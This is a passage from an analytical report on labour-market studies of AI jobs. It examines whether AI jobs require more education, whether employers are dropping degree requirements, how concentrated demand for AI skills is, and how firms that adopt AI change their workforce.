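The same problem affects studies that look for particular kinds of skill. *Complement or substitute?* (Mäkelä, Bone and colleagues, 2024) compared AI jobs with other jobs in ten million US advertisements from 2018 to 2024, allowing for differences in education, experience, industry and other factors. It covered seven groups of skills that were expected to be useful alongside AI. Employers asked for five of these more often in AI jobs: analytical thinking, technical proficiency, teamwork, resilience and "self-efficiency", which covers traits such as self-motivation and self-discipline. There was no significant difference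 for ethics or digital literacy. The digital literacy group consists mostly of "computer literacy", which few employers would think to list in an advertisement for a machine-learning engineer.

An advertisement counted as asking for a group of skills if it mentioned just one of them, so longer advertisements were more likely to count here too. The labels are also loose. For example, an advertisement that asks for tactfulness or courage counts as asking for resilience. The results support the view that AI jobs ask for more than technical skill, but they are weaker evidence that AI is the reason.

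### Comparing AI jobs with similar jobs

The degree gap does not come only from computing jobs. *Degree Requirements are Dropping*, a Lightcast article by Hatton and Milde, compared AI jobs with other US jobs within broad career areas, looking only at jobs that have traditionally required a degree. In 2025, AI jobs were more likely to require a four-year degree in every area, including computing, except community and social services, where 54.7% of AI jobs and 54.8% of all jobs required one. More than half of all AI jobs were outside the tech industry.

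But each career area covers a wide range of jobs. In healthcare, an AI job might be for a data scientist or a radiologist, while many of the other advertisements are for nurses. Hatton and Milde suggest that AI jobs may be more specialised or more senior than other jobs in the same career area. They also suggest that employers may have added AI to an existing job without reconsidering the degree they already required. In either case, AI would not be the reason these jobs have higher requirements.

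The extra demand for other skills also appears outside computing jobs. When Mäkelä and colleagues looked separately at management, business and finance, sales, and office jobs, the differences between AI jobs and others were generally much larger than in the full sample. They expected this, because AI has long been part of a data scientist's work but is a recent addition to a sales manager's. However, each broad group still contains different jobs, and a sales director is more likely than a sales assistant to need both AI skills and analytical thinking.

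In *How Generative AI Adoption Alters the Demand for Cognitive and Social Skills*, Gulati, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) compared jobs in the same occupation at the same firm. They studied almost seven million advertisements from 595 US public companies between January 2022 and December 2024. They divided the jobs into 41,852 narrow roles, such as solutions architect, and identified 3,569 roles in which at least one advertisement mentioned generative AI.

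Cognitive skills such as problem solving and critical thinking already made up a larger share of the skills listed for these roles than for the others from January to October 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The difference was 0.2 percentage points, or 6.9% of the average share. There was no clear difference in social skills. Employers therefore seem to have added generative AI to jobs that were already somewhat more analytical. A study that looked only at advertisements from 2024 might have attributed this earlier difference to AI.

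Gulati and colleagues followed the same roles over time and found no detectable change in the share of cognitive skills after ChatGPT's release, relative to other roles. The number of skills that were neither cognitive nor social grew roughly 2.4% more than in other roles, which is about a third of one skill for a job that lists 14. The main results held when the researchers excluded terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering", so the increase isn't simply the AI skill itself.

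*Artificial Intelligence and Skills* (2026) finds that firms list more skills for the same occupation as their AI capability grows, but it estimates the increase at only 0.02%. This estimate covers all the jobs a firm advertises, including those that don't ask for AI skills, so the increase could be larger in jobs that do.

One finding suggests that AI jobs differ from similar jobs more than this. According to *Pay and Beyond*, Alekseeva and colleagues found that employers offered more pay for AI skills even within the same firm and within the same job title. But employers may pay more because people with AI skills are scarce, even if the job is no harder and applicants don't need a higher degree.

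Most of the skills gap seems to disappear when the jobs are closely matched. None of these studies compares degree requirements for AI jobs and other jobs in the same occupation at the same firm, so it is unclear how much of the education gap would remain. Much of it would probably disappear too, because AI jobs are concentrated in occupations and firms that already have high requirements.

### Building AI or using a chatbot

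The answer also depends on what counts as an AI skill. The term can cover both training a neural network and drafting emails with ChatGPT, and everyday use has become a larger part of it over the past few years. Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026) uses a Lightcast list of AI skills that changes every year and now includes AI ethics and governance. According to Lightcast's *The Generative AI Job Market*, the number of job advertisements outside IT that ask for generative AI skills increased ninefold between 2022 and 2024.

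PwC's UK figures separate "AI developer" jobs, which ask for advanced AI skills, from "AI user" jobs, which ask for AI literacy or the ability to apply AI. There were about 180,000 AI jobs in 2025, or 2.2% of UK job advertisements. PwC's growth figures imply that about 166,000 of them, more than nine in ten, were user jobs and about 15,000 were developer jobs. However, the most striking education figures, such as Donaldson's 99%, describe people who build AI.

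Donaldson's three groups show that a wider definition of AI jobs includes jobs with lower requirements. Among advertisements that named a qualification, 37% of those for experts asked for a PhD, compared with 24% of those for implementers. The share asking for a PhD would probably be lower still if the search had included office and sales jobs.

As jobs that involve using AI, rather than developing it, make up a larger share of all AI jobs, the average education requirement can fall even if no employer changes what it asks for.

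For user jobs, the education requirement mostly comes from the underlying occupation. A law firm hiring a solicitor who can use a chatbot will still ask for legal qualifications. Gulati and colleagues come closest to testing this kind of AI skill, since they searched for terms such as "ChatGPT", "Microsoft Copilot" and "large language model" and deliberately left out "machine learning". They found only small changes in the skills employers listed. More than half of their generative AI roles were in computing and mathematical occupations, but the main results held when they excluded these occupations.

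Some advertisements may be counted as AI jobs even though they ask for no AI skills. Mäkelä and colleagues dropped the terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" from their list because these may describe the company instead of the job. If the terms had stayed, an accountant's job could count as an AI job because the firm calls itself a leader in artificial intelligence. Such mistakes would make AI jobs look more like ordinary ones, or more like the jobs AI companies tend to advertise.

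Cyprus Mail's *AI skills demand hits record high despite broader UK hiring slump* (2026) reports that UK demand for AI skills reached a record in the first half of 2026, while job postings for graduates were at their lowest since 2020. The figures come from the job site Indeed.

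## Are employers dropping degree requirements for AI jobs?

Skills-based hiring means choosing applicants for their specific skills rather than their qualifications. For example, an employer might remove "bachelor's degree" from a job advertisement and instead ask for experience with PyTorch, a toolkit for building neural networks. In October 2023, LinkedIn executives pitched this approach to 2,000 leading US recruiters. Axios' *AI threatens to dethrone the 4-year college degree* (2023) reported that AI could make degrees merely "nice-to-have".

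Employers seem to mention degrees less often in ads for AI jobs than they used to, at least in the United Kingdom. But an employer that stops asking for a degree may still hire graduates, and in the United States nearly everyone who gets an AI job has a degree.

### What UK advertisements say

Bone, Ehlinger and Stephany (2024), in *Skills or Degree?*, examined about 11 million UK job advertisements from January 2018 to June 2024, using data from Lightcast. They counted an advertisement as an AI job if it listed at least one of 157 skills. Most of these are clearly AI skills, such as deep learning, but the list also includes "Interactive Kiosk" and "Programmatic Media Buying", which is the automated purchase of advertising space.

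Advertisements for AI jobs listed 15 to 16 skills on average, compared with about five for all jobs, though longer advertisements are also more likely to be classified as AI jobs. About 33% of AI jobs stated an education requirement, compared with 12% of jobs that were neither AI nor "green" (environmental) jobs. The share for AI jobs fell by about 5 percentage points, from 36% in 2018 to around 31% in 2023, which Bone and colleagues describe as a 15% decline. These education requirements appear to include technical qualifications below a bachelor's degree.

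These percentages count a blank as no degree requirement. Calculated the same way, Donaldson's figures, also from Lightcast, were 46% to 56%. The choice of jobs to count therefore makes a bigger difference than the whole change between 2018 and 2023.

The fall could also have happened without any employer dropping a requirement. Imagine that 40% of advertisements for AI developers state a degree and 20% of those for other AI jobs do. If developers make up 80% of AI jobs, the overall share is 36%. If they shrink to 55% because marketing and sales teams have started asking for AI skills too, the overall share is

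$$0.55 \times 40\% + 0.45 \times 20\% = 31\%.$$

In this invented example, the entire fall comes from a shift between occupations. Bone and colleagues adjusted for the mix of occupations when they measured the growth of AI jobs, but not when they reported the fall in education requirements. Generative AI is also unlikely to have caused much of the fall, since most of the period came before ChatGPT.

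### What employers pay for AI skills and degrees

Bone and colleagues also compared the pay that employers offer for AI skills and for degrees. They used the equation

$$\ln(\text{pay}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{AI} + \beta_2\,\text{education} + \beta_3\,\text{experience} + \text{controls} + \varepsilon.$$

"AI" equals 1 if the advertisement lists an AI skill and 0 if not. "Education" is a set of yes-or-no variables, one for each level of qualification. The controls account for differences between years, regions, 16 industries and nine broad groups of occupations. Only 39% of the advertisements stated a salary, and the calculation used 899,160 of them, less than a tenth of the total.

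| The advertisement asks for | Estimate | Extra pay offered |
|---|---|---|
| An AI skill | 0.23 | 26% |
| A bachelor's degree | 0.08 | 8% |
| A master's degree | 0.13 | 14% |
| A PhD | 0.33 | 39% |

The estimates are in logarithms, and the last column converts them exactly to percentages. Bone and colleagues read the logarithms directly as percentages, so press coverage gives 23% for AI skills and 33% for a PhD. The extra pay for a degree is relative to job advertisements that name no qualification.

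By this measure, an AI skill is worth more than a master's degree. That doesn't mean someone choosing between a master's and a short course in machine learning should take the course. The comparison uses only nine occupation groups, and the UK's official classification puts nurses, teachers and software developers in the same one, so part of the 26% may be the difference in pay between a developer and a nurse. The method also leaves out much of what a degree is worth, because one of the main benefits of a degree is getting into a better-paid occupation group.

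The University of Oxford's press release, *Skills-based hiring driving salary premiums in AI sector*, makes the stronger claim that science, engineering and technology jobs requiring AI expertise pay three times as much as those asking only for a degree. This seems inconsistent with the study, in which AI jobs offered about £50,000 on average, compared with slightly under £30,000 for all jobs.

Among AI jobs alone, the extra pay for a degree almost disappeared. Jobs asking for a master's degree paid slightly more than those that named no qualification, jobs asking for a PhD showed no statistically significant premium, and jobs asking for a bachelor's degree paid less. Small premiums for master's degrees and PhDs reappeared once Bone and colleagues allowed for experience. They take these results as evidence that employers now reward skills instead of degrees. But pay would look the same if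 nearly all of these employers hired graduates and only some of them asked for a degree.

### Why an employer might not mention a degree

Bone and colleagues argue that because AI skills are scarce, employers drop the degree requirement to reach more applicants. Employers have responded to shortages this way before. In the United States, the share of advertisements for intensive-care nurses that required a bachelor's degree fell from 35% in 2019 to 23% in 2020, when hospitals urgently needed staff for the COVID-19 pandemic. During the financial crisis of 2007 to 2010, when applicants were plentiful, more employers asked for degrees. If a shortage explains why fewer AI jobs require degrees, employers may put the requirement back once they have enough applicants.

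The researchers tested this by comparing 26 groups of occupations over six years. Where the share of AI jobs was 1 percentage point higher, the premium for AI skills was about 10 percentage points higher, though some of the occupations with the largest shares may always have paid well for technical skill. The premium for degrees was lower where the share of AI jobs was higher, but the evidence for this was weak (significant only at the 10% level). Growth in demand over the previous two years made no detectable difference to either premium. This counts against the shortage explanation, because shortages should be worst where demand has recently jumped.

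Another possibility is that employers now learn more from a list of skills than from a diploma. A degree signals that someone can learn difficult things, even if the job never uses what they studied, but it is weaker evidence that a graduate from 2012 can train a language model. Many universities have only recently set up AI degrees, so plenty of capable people don't have one. An employer that lists 15 skills in an advertisement can look for the right knowledge directly.

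LinkedIn's data loosely fit this explanation. Rijo (2026), in *LinkedIn members with AI literacy skills 78% more likely to be hired*, reports that only 1.2% of members list an AI skill. Members who list AI literacy may get hired more often for other reasons, such as being younger, working in a growing industry or updating their profile because they are looking for a job. Adding a skill to a profile is also easy, so employers may stop trusting this signal if everyone starts to use it.

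Employers may also leave out the degree because they take it for granted. A company that asks for published research on reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by trial and error, has little need to ask for a degree as well. Many people learn the skills listed in job ads while studying for a degree, so a long list of skills rules out many of the same applicants as a degree requirement would. In that case, an employer could drop the requirement and still get almost the same applicants.

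Each of these explanations can be true of some employers, but they have different consequences for people without degrees. If employers are responding to a shortage of workers, people without degrees benefit for as long as it lasts. The benefit may be permanent if employers trust skills as a signal. People without degrees gain almost nothing if employers leave the requirement out because they assume applicants have one.

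### Degree requirements in AI-exposed occupations

The consultancy PwC reported a larger fall in degree requirements in 2025, but for a different group of jobs. PwC's *The Fearless Future* (2025), the edition of its jobs barometer before the current one, draws on close to a billion job advertisements from six continents. It looks at AI-exposed occupations rather than AI jobs, so an ordinary accountant's job can count. PwC divides these jobs into those that AI "augments", by helping people do the work, and those that it "automates". According to BizTechReports' *AI linked to a fourfold increase in productivity growth* (2025), the share that required a degree changed as follows:

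| | 2019 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs that AI augments | 66% | 59% | −7 points |
| Jobs that AI automates | 53% | 44% | −9 points |

PwC, which sells advice to companies that are adopting AI, says in the UK edition of its *2025 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2025) that AI is "helping to democratise opportunity" for people who lack the time or money to get a degree. Its figures don't establish this. They start more than three years before ChatGPT was released, and PwC found that demand for degrees was falling in all jobs, though faster in those exposed to AI. Employers in many countries struggled to recruit after the pandemic, which may have led them to relax their requirements regardless of AI. A change in the mix of exposed occupations, or of countries in the data, could also lower the average demand for degrees.

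PwC's percentages are not comparable with the Oxford study's. PwC's figure for AI-augmented jobs requiring a degree is 59%, while the Oxford study's figure for AI jobs is only 31%, even though AI jobs tend to have higher requirements. PwC probably leaves out advertisements that name no qualification, which would raise its percentages. If so, the fall it reports could partly reflect a change in which employers mention education.

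The pattern also varies by country. In New Zealand, 81% of jobs highly exposed to AI required a degree, up 1 point since 2019, according to People Matters' *AI's global job impact revealed*. In less exposed jobs, the share rose from 39% to 46%. The gap between the two groups narrowed, as it did elsewhere, but in New Zealand this was because employers required degrees for more of the less exposed jobs. The share of jobs open to people without a degree fell in both groups.

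Requirements can also move in opposite directions within one country. *The paradox of AI and qualification requirements* (Litsardopoulos, 2025) examines a year of UK advertisements from the job search engine Adzuna. Across the whole market, demand for bachelor's degrees and PhDs fell, while demand for master's degrees and for vocational qualifications just below a bachelor's rose. But in IT jobs, demand for bachelor's degrees and PhDs rose, and demand for almost every other qualification fell. Litsardopoulos suggests that AI may let people with vocational qualifications do some work that used to need a graduate, while more sophisticated systems still need experts to run them. The data can't be used to test this because they don't show which employers use AI. Still, if UK employers were generally dropping degree requirements for AI work, one would expect to see it first in IT, where demand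 for bachelor's degrees rose.

### Who gets the jobs

In August 2026, LinkedIn published *The AI Talent Divide*, a report on the people hired for AI jobs. In the United States, 91% of these jobs went to people with at least a bachelor's degree, according to the technology news site CIO Dive. *Millennials are winning the AI talent wars* (Royle, 2026) reports that the share was above 95% for heads of AI, AI directors and technical staff. LinkedIn concluded that AI jobs appear "increasingly concentrated among workers with higher levels of formal education", which differs sharply from its pitch to recruiters three years earlier.

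The gap between the 91% of US hires who had a degree and the 31% of UK advertisements that mentioned one is too large for differences in country and year to explain fully. It suggests that many employers who don't mention a degree still hire someone who has one. This best fits the idea that employers assume applicants will have a degree, though graduates may also have more of the listed skills.

Fewer than four in ten Americans have a bachelor's degree, but the 91% can't be fairly compared with that share because LinkedIn's members are probably more educated than the population as a whole. Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026) explains that LinkedIn took its information on hires from members' profiles, so the data leave out people without one. A fair comparison would use the share of graduates among LinkedIn members hired for other jobs in the same occupations.

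People without degrees who get AI jobs are mostly at the bottom of the pay scale. Royle mentions data annotation, the work of labelling the text and images that AI systems learn from. Its median salary is $51,000, according to Axios, compared with about $177,000 for all AI jobs and $80,000 for other jobs. So a person without a degree can get an AI job and still earn less than the typical worker outside the industry. If companies hired many more annotators, the share of AI jobs held by people without degrees would rise, even if no more of them became engineers.

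LinkedIn also found that higher education can mean about $52,000 more in median pay within AI. The Oxford study found almost no extra pay for degrees in AI jobs, but it compared jobs within the same broad group of occupations, while LinkedIn's figure seems to include the difference in pay between an annotator and a head of AI. A degree may therefore matter a great deal for which AI job someone gets, but much less for the salary employers offer for a given job.

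Several large employers have said they no longer insist on degrees. Royle names Google and Apple, and Bone and colleagues report that IBM has made more than half of its US openings skills-based. LinkedIn's *Labor Market Report* (2026) estimates that companies could make their pool of potential AI workers 8.2 times larger if they focused on skills instead of degrees or job titles. The estimate counts potential candidates, not hires. Dropping job titles also brings in graduates who have the right skills but have never held an AI job, so the figure doesn't show how many of the extra candidates lack a degree. LinkedIn also has a commercial interest in skills-based hiring because it sells training courses and recruiting tools.

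Even if employers that drop education requirements do hire non-graduates, the small change in UK advertisements limits how many people could benefit. Between 2018 and 2023, about 5 in every 100 AI jobs stopped stating an education requirement. If each advertisement led to one hire and non-graduates got half of those five jobs, their share of all AI hires would rise by 2.5 percentage points. If they got one in ten, it would rise by half a point. Job advertisements can't show which figure is closer, because that would take data on who the same firm hired for the same job before and after dropping the requirement.

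## How concentrated is the demand for AI skills?

Demand for AI skills is concentrated in a group of jobs when that group makes up more of the AI jobs than of all jobs. Dividing one share by the other gives a simple measure:

$$\text{concentration ratio} = \frac{\text{group's share of AI jobs}}{\text{group's share of all jobs}}.$$

In a hypothetical labour market, employers post 1,000 job advertisements, 400 of which require a degree. Twenty of the 1,000 are for AI jobs, and 16 of those require a degree. Jobs that require a degree therefore make up 80% of AI advertisements and 40% of all advertisements, a ratio of 2. Jobs that don't require one make up 20% of AI advertisements and 60% of all advertisements, a ratio of one-third.

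Comparing the share of advertisements that ask for AI skills in each group gives the same ratio. That share is 4% for graduates' jobs (16 of 400) and 2% for all jobs, so the ratio is again 2. This method is useful because many studies publish only these shares. However, the highest possible ratio depends on the size of the group. If all 20 AI jobs required a degree, the ratio for graduates' jobs would be only 2.5, while a small occupation whose advertisements all asked for AI skills would have a ratio of 50.

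### Education and occupation

Galeano and colleagues at the Atlanta Fed also grouped their US advertisements by the lowest qualification each one lists. A group's concentration ratio is its rate divided by 1.7%, the rate for all advertisements in 2024.

| Lowest qualification named | Share asking for an AI skill, 2024 | Concentration ratio |
|---|---|---|
| PhD or professional degree | 5.3% | 3.1 |
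| Master's degree | 5.0% | 2.9 |
| Bachelor's degree | 4.7% | 2.8 |
| Associate degree (two years of college) | 1.4% | 0.8 |
| High school diploma or equivalent | 0.5% | 0.3 |

The first row shows that 5.3% of the jobs requiring a PhD or professional degree call for an AI skill. It doesn't show how many AI jobs require a PhD. The study's summary describes the 1.4% as covering jobs that require "at least an associate degree", but jobs that require a bachelor's degree or more have their own rows.

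Employers ask for AI skills much more often in jobs that require a bachelor's degree than in jobs that require an associate degree. They ask for them about as often in jobs that require a graduate degree as in jobs that require a bachelor's.

The ratio for graduates' jobs also depends on how researchers treat advertisements that list no qualification. Nearly 25% of AI jobs list none, and 9% of private-sector AI jobs specify a high school diploma or an associate degree, which leaves about 66% that specify at least a bachelor's. In the US sample from *Pay and Beyond*, 24% of all advertisements specified at least a bachelor's, so the ratio is about 2.8. Excluding advertisements that list no qualification raises the shares to 88% for AI jobs and 44% for all jobs, and lowers the ratio to 2.

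Demand for AI skills depends more on occupation than on education. In 2024, 12.3% of advertisements for computer and mathematical jobs asked for an AI skill, about 7 times the rate for all advertisements. No other broad occupation group had a rate above 3.2%, or 1.9 times the overall rate. Advertisements for computing jobs that asked for an associate degree or less were more likely to ask for an AI skill (6.2%) than the average advertisement that asked for a PhD or professional degree.

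Since 2010, demand for AI skills has grown at every level of education, but it has also become more concentrated in computing. In 2010, 1.6% of computing jobs asked for AI skills, about three times the 0.5% for all jobs. By 2024, the rate for computing jobs was seven times the rate for all jobs. Among jobs that ask for an associate degree, the rate rose from 0.4% to 1.4%, but the rate for all jobs rose just as fast, so the associate-degree rate stayed at about 0.8 times the overall rate.

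Graduates also have a wider choice of AI jobs. Among advertisements that asked for at least a bachelor's degree, seven occupation groups had both a higher AI rate and faster growth than the US average. Among advertisements that asked for less education, only computing did.

### AI in job titles

More recent counts are higher. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review, uses Lightcast data to put AI jobs at 2.56% of US advertisements in 2025. Its state figures imply a total of about 995,000 AI job advertisements. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reports a share of 5.9% for June 2026, compared with a previous peak of 3.3% in 2022. But this share overstates the demand for AI skills, because Indeed counts any advertisement that contains an AI term, and its researchers found that roughly a quarter of these gave little context for how the job would use AI.

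Employers are also putting AI in the titles of jobs that have existed for decades. Indeed Hiring Lab sorted US job advertisements into nearly 10,000 standard titles, such as "AI Engineer", and counted those with at least five advertisements in a quarter where the employer's own title mentioned AI. The count fell from 264 in early 2022 to 159 a year later, then rose to 822 in early 2026, or 8.3% of all standard titles. Of those 822, 63% were outside tech. Examples include "Physical Therapist (AI Documentation)" and "Real Estate Agent – AI Lead System Included", although the second seems to describe a tool the agent would get rather than a skill the job requires.

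| | Titles with AI, early 2026 | Share of all titles | Share outside tech |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 822 | 8.3% | 63% |
| Germany | 288 | 4.2% | 59% |
| United Kingdom | 160 | 2.7% | 54% |
| France | 138 | 3.3% | 54% |
| Netherlands | 84 | 2.2% | 58% |
| Spain | 81 | 2.3% | 36% |

The 63% is a share of job titles, not of advertisements, so a title with five AI advertisements counts as much as one with 5,000. If 63 non-tech titles had 10 AI advertisements each and 37 tech titles had 200 each, non-tech jobs would make up 63% of the titles but 8% of the advertisements. The number of titles can also rise without any change in concentration, because a title is counted only once it has five AI advertisements. If AI advertisements tripled in every occupation, a title that had two would have six and enter the count.

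Demand for AI skills remains uneven across occupations. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, the share of human resources job advertisements that mention AI doubled during 2025, from 4.4% to 8.8%, and the share in marketing rose from 8.4% to 14.9%. But the share in data and analytics, at 45%, was still about five times that in human resources.

### Are most AI jobs technical?

Lightcast's *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index* (2026) reports that most AI jobs are outside IT and that the share outside IT is rising. This is compatible with a high ratio for computing. If computing jobs were 6% of all advertisements, a ratio of 7 would make them 42% of AI jobs, which is still a minority.

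This is harder to reconcile with *Occupational Convergence or Divergence* (Hilman and Koltai, 2026), which used job advertisements collected from LinkedIn, Indeed and Glassdoor in ten countries between December 2025 and May 2026. In every country, roughly 75% to 85% of AI jobs were in science, engineering and other technical occupations. Most of the rest were in management and business.

A government agency in Singapore, one of the ten countries, reached nearly the opposite result. AsiaOne's *About 60% of AI-linked job postings in 2025 were for non-tech roles* (2026) describes the agency's study of more than 300,000 advertisements a year. The difference most likely comes from the search terms. The agency counted advertisements that mention AI, which would include one for a marketing manager who uses a chatbot. Hilman and Koltai started with "artificial intelligence", "data science", "data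 analytics" and "business intelligence", then had a language model expand the list. It added terms such as Python and SQL, which also appear in advertisements for ordinary programmers and data analysts.

Hilman and Koltai also asked whether AI skills are making occupations more alike. They linked each pair of occupations that had AI-related skills in common and weighted the link by the number of skills shared. With a minimum of two shared skills per link, most broad occupation groups were connected. When they raised the minimum to 802, only computing, business and finance, and architecture and engineering remained. They concluded that technical occupations are converging on a common set of skills, led by Python, SQL, machine learning and data analysis, while most other occupations are not.

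The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion. All four of those skills were among the search terms, so they would be expected to dominate the results. Occupations with more advertisements will also tend to share more skills with other groups, because 50,000 advertisements will mention more different skills than 500. The data cover a single six-month period, so they can show that occupations are similar but not that they are becoming more so. Data scientists and software developers probably shared Python and SQL long before generative AI.

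### Sectors, firms and places

Demand for AI skills varies almost as much between sectors as between occupations. The figures below come from Stanford HAI, and the ratio is each sector's 2025 rate divided by the national rate of 2.56%.

| US sector | AI jobs as a share of its advertisements, 2024 | 2025 | Growth in the share | Concentration ratio, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 7.8% | 13.2% | 69% | 5.2 |
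| Professional, scientific and technical services | 4.4% | 6.5% | 47% | 2.5 |
| Finance and insurance | 3.3% | 5.3% | 63% | 2.1 |
| Real estate | 1.1% | 2.1% | 93% | 0.8 |
| Transport and warehousing | 0.8% | 1.3% | 55% | 0.5 |
| Administrative support and waste management | 0.35% | 0.46% | 31% | 0.2 |

Real estate had the fastest growth in this table, but it gained one AI job per 100 advertisements, while the information sector, which includes software publishers, gained more than five. The sector with the fastest growth can therefore differ from the one with most of the new AI jobs.

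Demand for AI skills looks extremely concentrated in a few firms, but large firms post most job advertisements of every kind. Indeed Hiring Lab found that 1% of US firms posted almost 90% of AI-related advertisements in 2025, and that only 5.7% of firms had posted any by November of that year. If that 1% also posted 60% of all advertisements, their share of AI-related advertisements would be only about 1.5 times their share of all advertisements.

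The same problem affects the comparison between large and small firms. Half of the largest 1% of firms had at least one AI-related advertisement, compared with 1.3% of the smallest third. But Indeed measured a firm's size by how many advertisements it posted, and a firm that posts more has more chances to mention AI. If 4% of advertisements mentioned AI at random, a firm with one advertisement would have a 4% chance of being counted, and a firm with 50 would have an 87% chance. The largest firms probably post hundreds each, so nearly all of them would be counted if mentions were random. Only half were, so AI hiring seems to be concentrated in particular large firms. More firms use AI than hire for it, and the US Census Bureau's survey found that around 17% of firms were using AI at the end of 2025.

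California had 17.2% of US AI jobs in 2025, down from more than 25% in 2012. AI jobs made up 4.3% of the state's job advertisements, 1.7 times the national share. Texas had the second-largest number of AI jobs because it is a big state, but their share of its advertisements was only 0.9 times the national share. Washington, D.C., had just 1.4% of the country's AI jobs, but they made up the highest share of local advertisements, 2.4 times the national share. Across countries, the share of advertisements that asked for AI skills ranged from 4.7% in Singapore to 0.4% in Croatia, with 1.9% in the United Kingdom and 1.1% in Germany.

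### How much AI jobs can add to the demand for graduates

AI jobs are still a small part of the labour market. The official count of US job vacancies rose from 7.5 million in September to 7.7 million in October (Inside INdiana Business, *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October, most since 2024*, 2026). If AI jobs made up the same share of vacancies as of online advertisements, there would be about 200,000 AI vacancies by Lightcast's 2025 measure and 450,000 by Indeed's June 2026 measure. Both estimates are probably too high, because online advertisements over-represent office work. The one-month rise in total vacancies was about as large as the lower estimate of all AI vacancies. Finance and professional services led October's openings (Irwin, *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, 2026), and most of those jobs were probably not AI jobs.

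By a rough estimate from the Atlanta Fed's figures, the growth of AI jobs raised the share of US job advertisements requiring a degree by about half a percentage point between 2010 and 2024. Over that period, AI jobs rose from about 5 to 17 in every 1,000 advertisements. If two-thirds of AI jobs require a degree, about eight of the 12 extra jobs do, compared with about three of 12 ordinary jobs. The difference is about five in every 1,000 advertisements.

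A modest fall in demand for graduates in other jobs could outweigh the demand from AI jobs. Of every 1,000 job advertisements in 2024, about 11 were for AI jobs that required a degree and about 229 were for other jobs that did. A 5% fall in the second group would have removed as many openings for graduates as all the AI jobs provided. If 5.9% of advertisements were for AI jobs and two-thirds of those still required a degree, the second group would have to fall by about 19% to have the same effect.

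Even these estimates may be too high, because they assume that each new AI job takes the place of an average job. When an employer adds "ChatGPT" to an advertisement for a marketing manager, the number of AI jobs goes up but the demand for graduates stays the same. At the end of 2025, tech advertisements that mentioned AI were about 45% above their February 2020 level, while tech advertisements as a whole were 34% below theirs, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. In Australia, advertisements mentioning AI skills on the job site SEEK rose by 72.6% in the year to October 2026, while all advertisements fell by 6.4%, according to Dynamic Business' *What SEEK's new jobs data reveals about which roles AI is taking*. If AI jobs started at 1.8% of the market, Lightcast's figure for Australia in 2025, that growth added only about 1.3% to the total number of advertisements.

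Counts of AI jobs also leave out some of the work that AI creates for people without degrees. An electrician's job at a data centre usually requires no AI skills, so it would not count as an AI job even though AI is the reason for it. SEEK's advertisements for data centre jobs grew 78.7% over the same year. In the United States, Indeed Hiring Lab describes surging demand for installation and maintenance workers with specialised electrical knowledge to help build data centres.

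## Do firms that adopt AI employ a more educated workforce?

US companies that recruited more AI specialists in the 2010s also saw a rise in the share of their staff with degrees. AI may not be the reason, because these companies tended to have more educated staff to begin with. Some research on China and Brazil has found the opposite pattern. Among US firms that now pay for generative AI, the heaviest spenders have grown faster, but the share of their staff with degrees has not clearly changed.

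### US companies before chatbots

*Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2022) followed about 1,200 listed US companies from 2010 to 2018. It left out the technology sectors to study firms that use AI rather than produce it.

Job advertisements don't show who works at a company, so the researchers used résumés from Cognism, a data company where one of them worked. The résumés covered 64% of full-time US workers in 2018 and listed people's employers, job titles, degrees and fields of study.

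They measured a company's investment in AI by the share of its employees who had AI skills. To decide which skills counted, they took about 15,000 skills from Burning Glass job advertisements and gave each one a score:

$$\text{AI score} = \frac{\text{advertisements listing the skill and a core AI term}}{\text{advertisements listing the skill}}.$$

The core terms were artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and natural language processing. "Recurrent neural network", a type of machine-learning model, scored 0.965, while Microsoft Office scored 0.003. The researchers then searched the résumés for the 67 terms most closely related to AI, and counted an employee as an AI worker if one appeared in their job title or description, or in a patent, publication or award from around that time.

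This measure works best for companies that build AI with their own staff. A bank that bought AI fraud-detection software but hired no specialists would appear not to use AI.

The main calculation compares changes over the eight years:

$$\Delta \text{education share} = \beta\,\Delta \text{AI share} + \text{controls for 2010} + \text{industry} + \varepsilon.$$

The results below are for a one-standard-deviation increase in the AI share, which is about 2.5 extra AI workers per 1,000 employees. Even an increase this small was unusual, since the AI share didn't change in the median company.

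| Group of employees | Change in share of workforce, 2010–2018 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| No college degree | −7.3 |
| Associate or bachelor's degree | +3.7 |
| Master's degree | +2.9 |
| Doctorate (including law degrees) | +0.6 |
| Latest degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) | +2.9 |
| Latest degree in social science | −0.7 |
| Junior staff | +1.6 |
| Team leaders and middle managers | −0.8 |
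| Senior managers | −0.8 |

These figures are percentage points, although the paper gives them as percentages, as does Ivanchev (2023) in *Artificial intelligence and firm-level labor and organizational dynamics*, a summary for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. At a company where 40% of staff had no degree, that share would fall to 32.7%, not 37.1%.

The AI workers themselves account for very little of this change. For every 1,000 employees, an increase of 2.5 AI workers was associated with a decrease of 73 employees without a degree. Either each AI worker changed the work of many colleagues, or these companies were also changing in other ways, such as opening research centres or moving out of manufacturing.

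The share of employees without a degree can fall even if none of them lose their jobs. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 400 of them without a degree. If it hires 223 graduates and dismisses nobody, that share falls from 40% to 32.7%. This could well have happened, because the same researchers had earlier found that companies investing in AI grew faster.

Babina and colleagues suggest that companies needed fewer managers because AI gave ordinary employees better information for making their own decisions. "Junior" here includes experienced staff who manage nobody, so the rise in junior staff does not necessarily mean more jobs for new graduates.

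The companies' job advertisements give only weak support to the results on education. A one-standard-deviation increase in the AI share was associated with 0.52 more years of required education, but the data probably count advertisements with no stated requirement as zero years. That would explain why the average company's requirement fell by an implausible 3.6 years between 2010 and 2018. Advertisements that did state a requirement averaged 14.5 years. If so, the whole 0.52 could come from fewer than four in every 100 advertisements starting to mention education. Required experience did not change significantly once the researchers added their controls.

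### Educated firms invest more in AI

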